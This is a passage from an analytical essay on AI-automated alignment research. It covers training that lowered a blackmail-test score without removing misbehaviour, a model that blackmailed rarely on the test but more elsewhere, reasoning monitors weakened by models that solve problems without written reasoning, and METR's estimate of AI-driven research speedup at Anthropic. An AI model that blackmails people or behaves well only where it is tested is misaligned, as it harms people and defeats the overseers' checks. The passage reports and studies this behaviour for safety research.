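| None | none | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the test, answered without misbehaving | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with answers that also discuss ethics | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| A larger set of these | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to people who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

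The models in the last two rows have the same score but behaved differently outside the test. The model trained on advice did best on a broader automated audit, although its training included no situations in which the AI itself had to act. Training directly on test-like cases lowered the test score without reducing misbehaviour on separate audits. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes a problem harder to detect without doing much to remove it.

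An agent told to minimise the score in this table would have had no reason to choose advice over the larger set of dilemmas, and might well have chosen the dilemmas because they look more like the test. Something like this happened with a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained partly on dilemmas resembling the test. The model almost never resorted to blackmail on the test, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in very different situations.

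What a model learns from an example can also depend on its earlier training. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about how their developer wanted them to behave, then on examples of good behaviour. Two models given identical examples could still adopt different values if their earlier documents differed, so a researcher could not have predicted those values from the examples alone.

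Anthropic's researchers have not solved this. Lindsey (2026) wrote in December, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". He also reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. That makes automated research harder to supervise with monitors that rely on written reasoning, such as the one from Chen and colleagues.

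*Teaching Claude Why* gives grounds for some optimism, because the audits did show which training worked more widely. Other methods also carried over. In one experiment, documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's account of how Claude should behave), combined with stories about well-behaved AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Chen and colleagues were right to use an unseen benchmark and separate audits as a precaution. But an audit stops being independent once people or agents choose methods by its results, so a laboratory that runs more searches will need more fresh audits.

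### How much AI has sped up research at Anthropic

The best evidence of faster research inside a company concerns capabilities. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

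Its main public measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The figures below come from a summary in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| AECI, Anthropic's models only | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same data with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
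| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The lower figure for all developers may mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later improvement, or that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do. METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, but it is very unsure.

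Readers can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The company said the information could help other developers move faster. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR observed no bottleneck that would stop research from speeding up further, but that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. That analysis could have been some of the best evidence on whether researchers or compute limit research at an AI company.

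Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes it as capabilities progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, where AI is plausibly the cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, basing this on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed.

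Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the redacted evidence, calculates that AI must have sped up Anthropic's researchers by much more than a factor of two. Models also improve because companies train them with more compute, so she estimates that progress in algorithms must be two to three times as fast. If research labour and compute for experiments matter equally in finding better algorithms, as in a Cobb–Douglas function with equal weights, labour must have grown by the square of that, a factor of four to nine. She raises this to about ten because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about 12 times. If compute has two-thirds of the weight, as Ho and Whitfill estimated for AI companies, labour must have grown by a factor of eight to 27, before Cotra's adjustment for easy ideas running out.

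### Whether alignment is speeding up as much

Alignment appears to have no comparable measurement. METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, and AECI combines benchmarks of what models can do, so neither shows whether researchers are getting better at making models behave as intended. Chen and colleagues acknowledge in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* that whether automation speeds up progress on alignment "is hard to measure". Anthropic has scores from its automated audits, but it has changed the audits over time, and scores could improve because models were trained on similar cases.

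As a rough calculation, suppose agents do the scored part of alignment research ten times faster and leave the rest unchanged. Alignment research as a whole would then double in speed only if the scored part had taken up at least 56% of researchers' time. If it had taken up 30%, the whole would speed up by a factor of less than 1.4.

That shortfall would matter if more capable models bring new problems. Suppose a company encounters ten new alignment problems a year and solves ten. If its capabilities progress doubles and its alignment research becomes 1.4 times as fast, it will encounter 20 problems a year and solve 14, so its backlog of unsolved problems will grow by six a year.

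METR could ask Anthropic's safety researchers the same questions it asked about capabilities, and Anthropic could run one fixed set of private audits on each new model. Together these would show whether alignment is keeping up on the problems people can already test, though neither would cover conceptual work. Without such figures, Anthropic's acceleration is a reason for concern about alignment, because all the measured gains are in capabilities.

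### More papers on fewer topics

AI may speed up some parts of alignment research more than others. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) analysed 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. But the range of topics shrank by about 5%, and scientists engaged with each other's work 22% less. AI seemed to draw scientists towards subjects with plenty of data.

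The threefold difference probably overstates what AI did for these scientists, since productive people may be quicker to adopt new tools. Most of the papers came before research agents and used older kinds of machine learning. A field that produced three times as much on a 5% narrower range of topics would still be much better off.

Alignment research could narrow more than that, since Chen and colleagues' agents mostly converged on the same few techniques. Agents also need benchmarks to make progress in alignment, much as they need data in the natural sciences. A funder who gave every alignment group cheap agents could get far more work on sycophancy and jailbreaks but hardly any more on failures that nobody knows how to test for.
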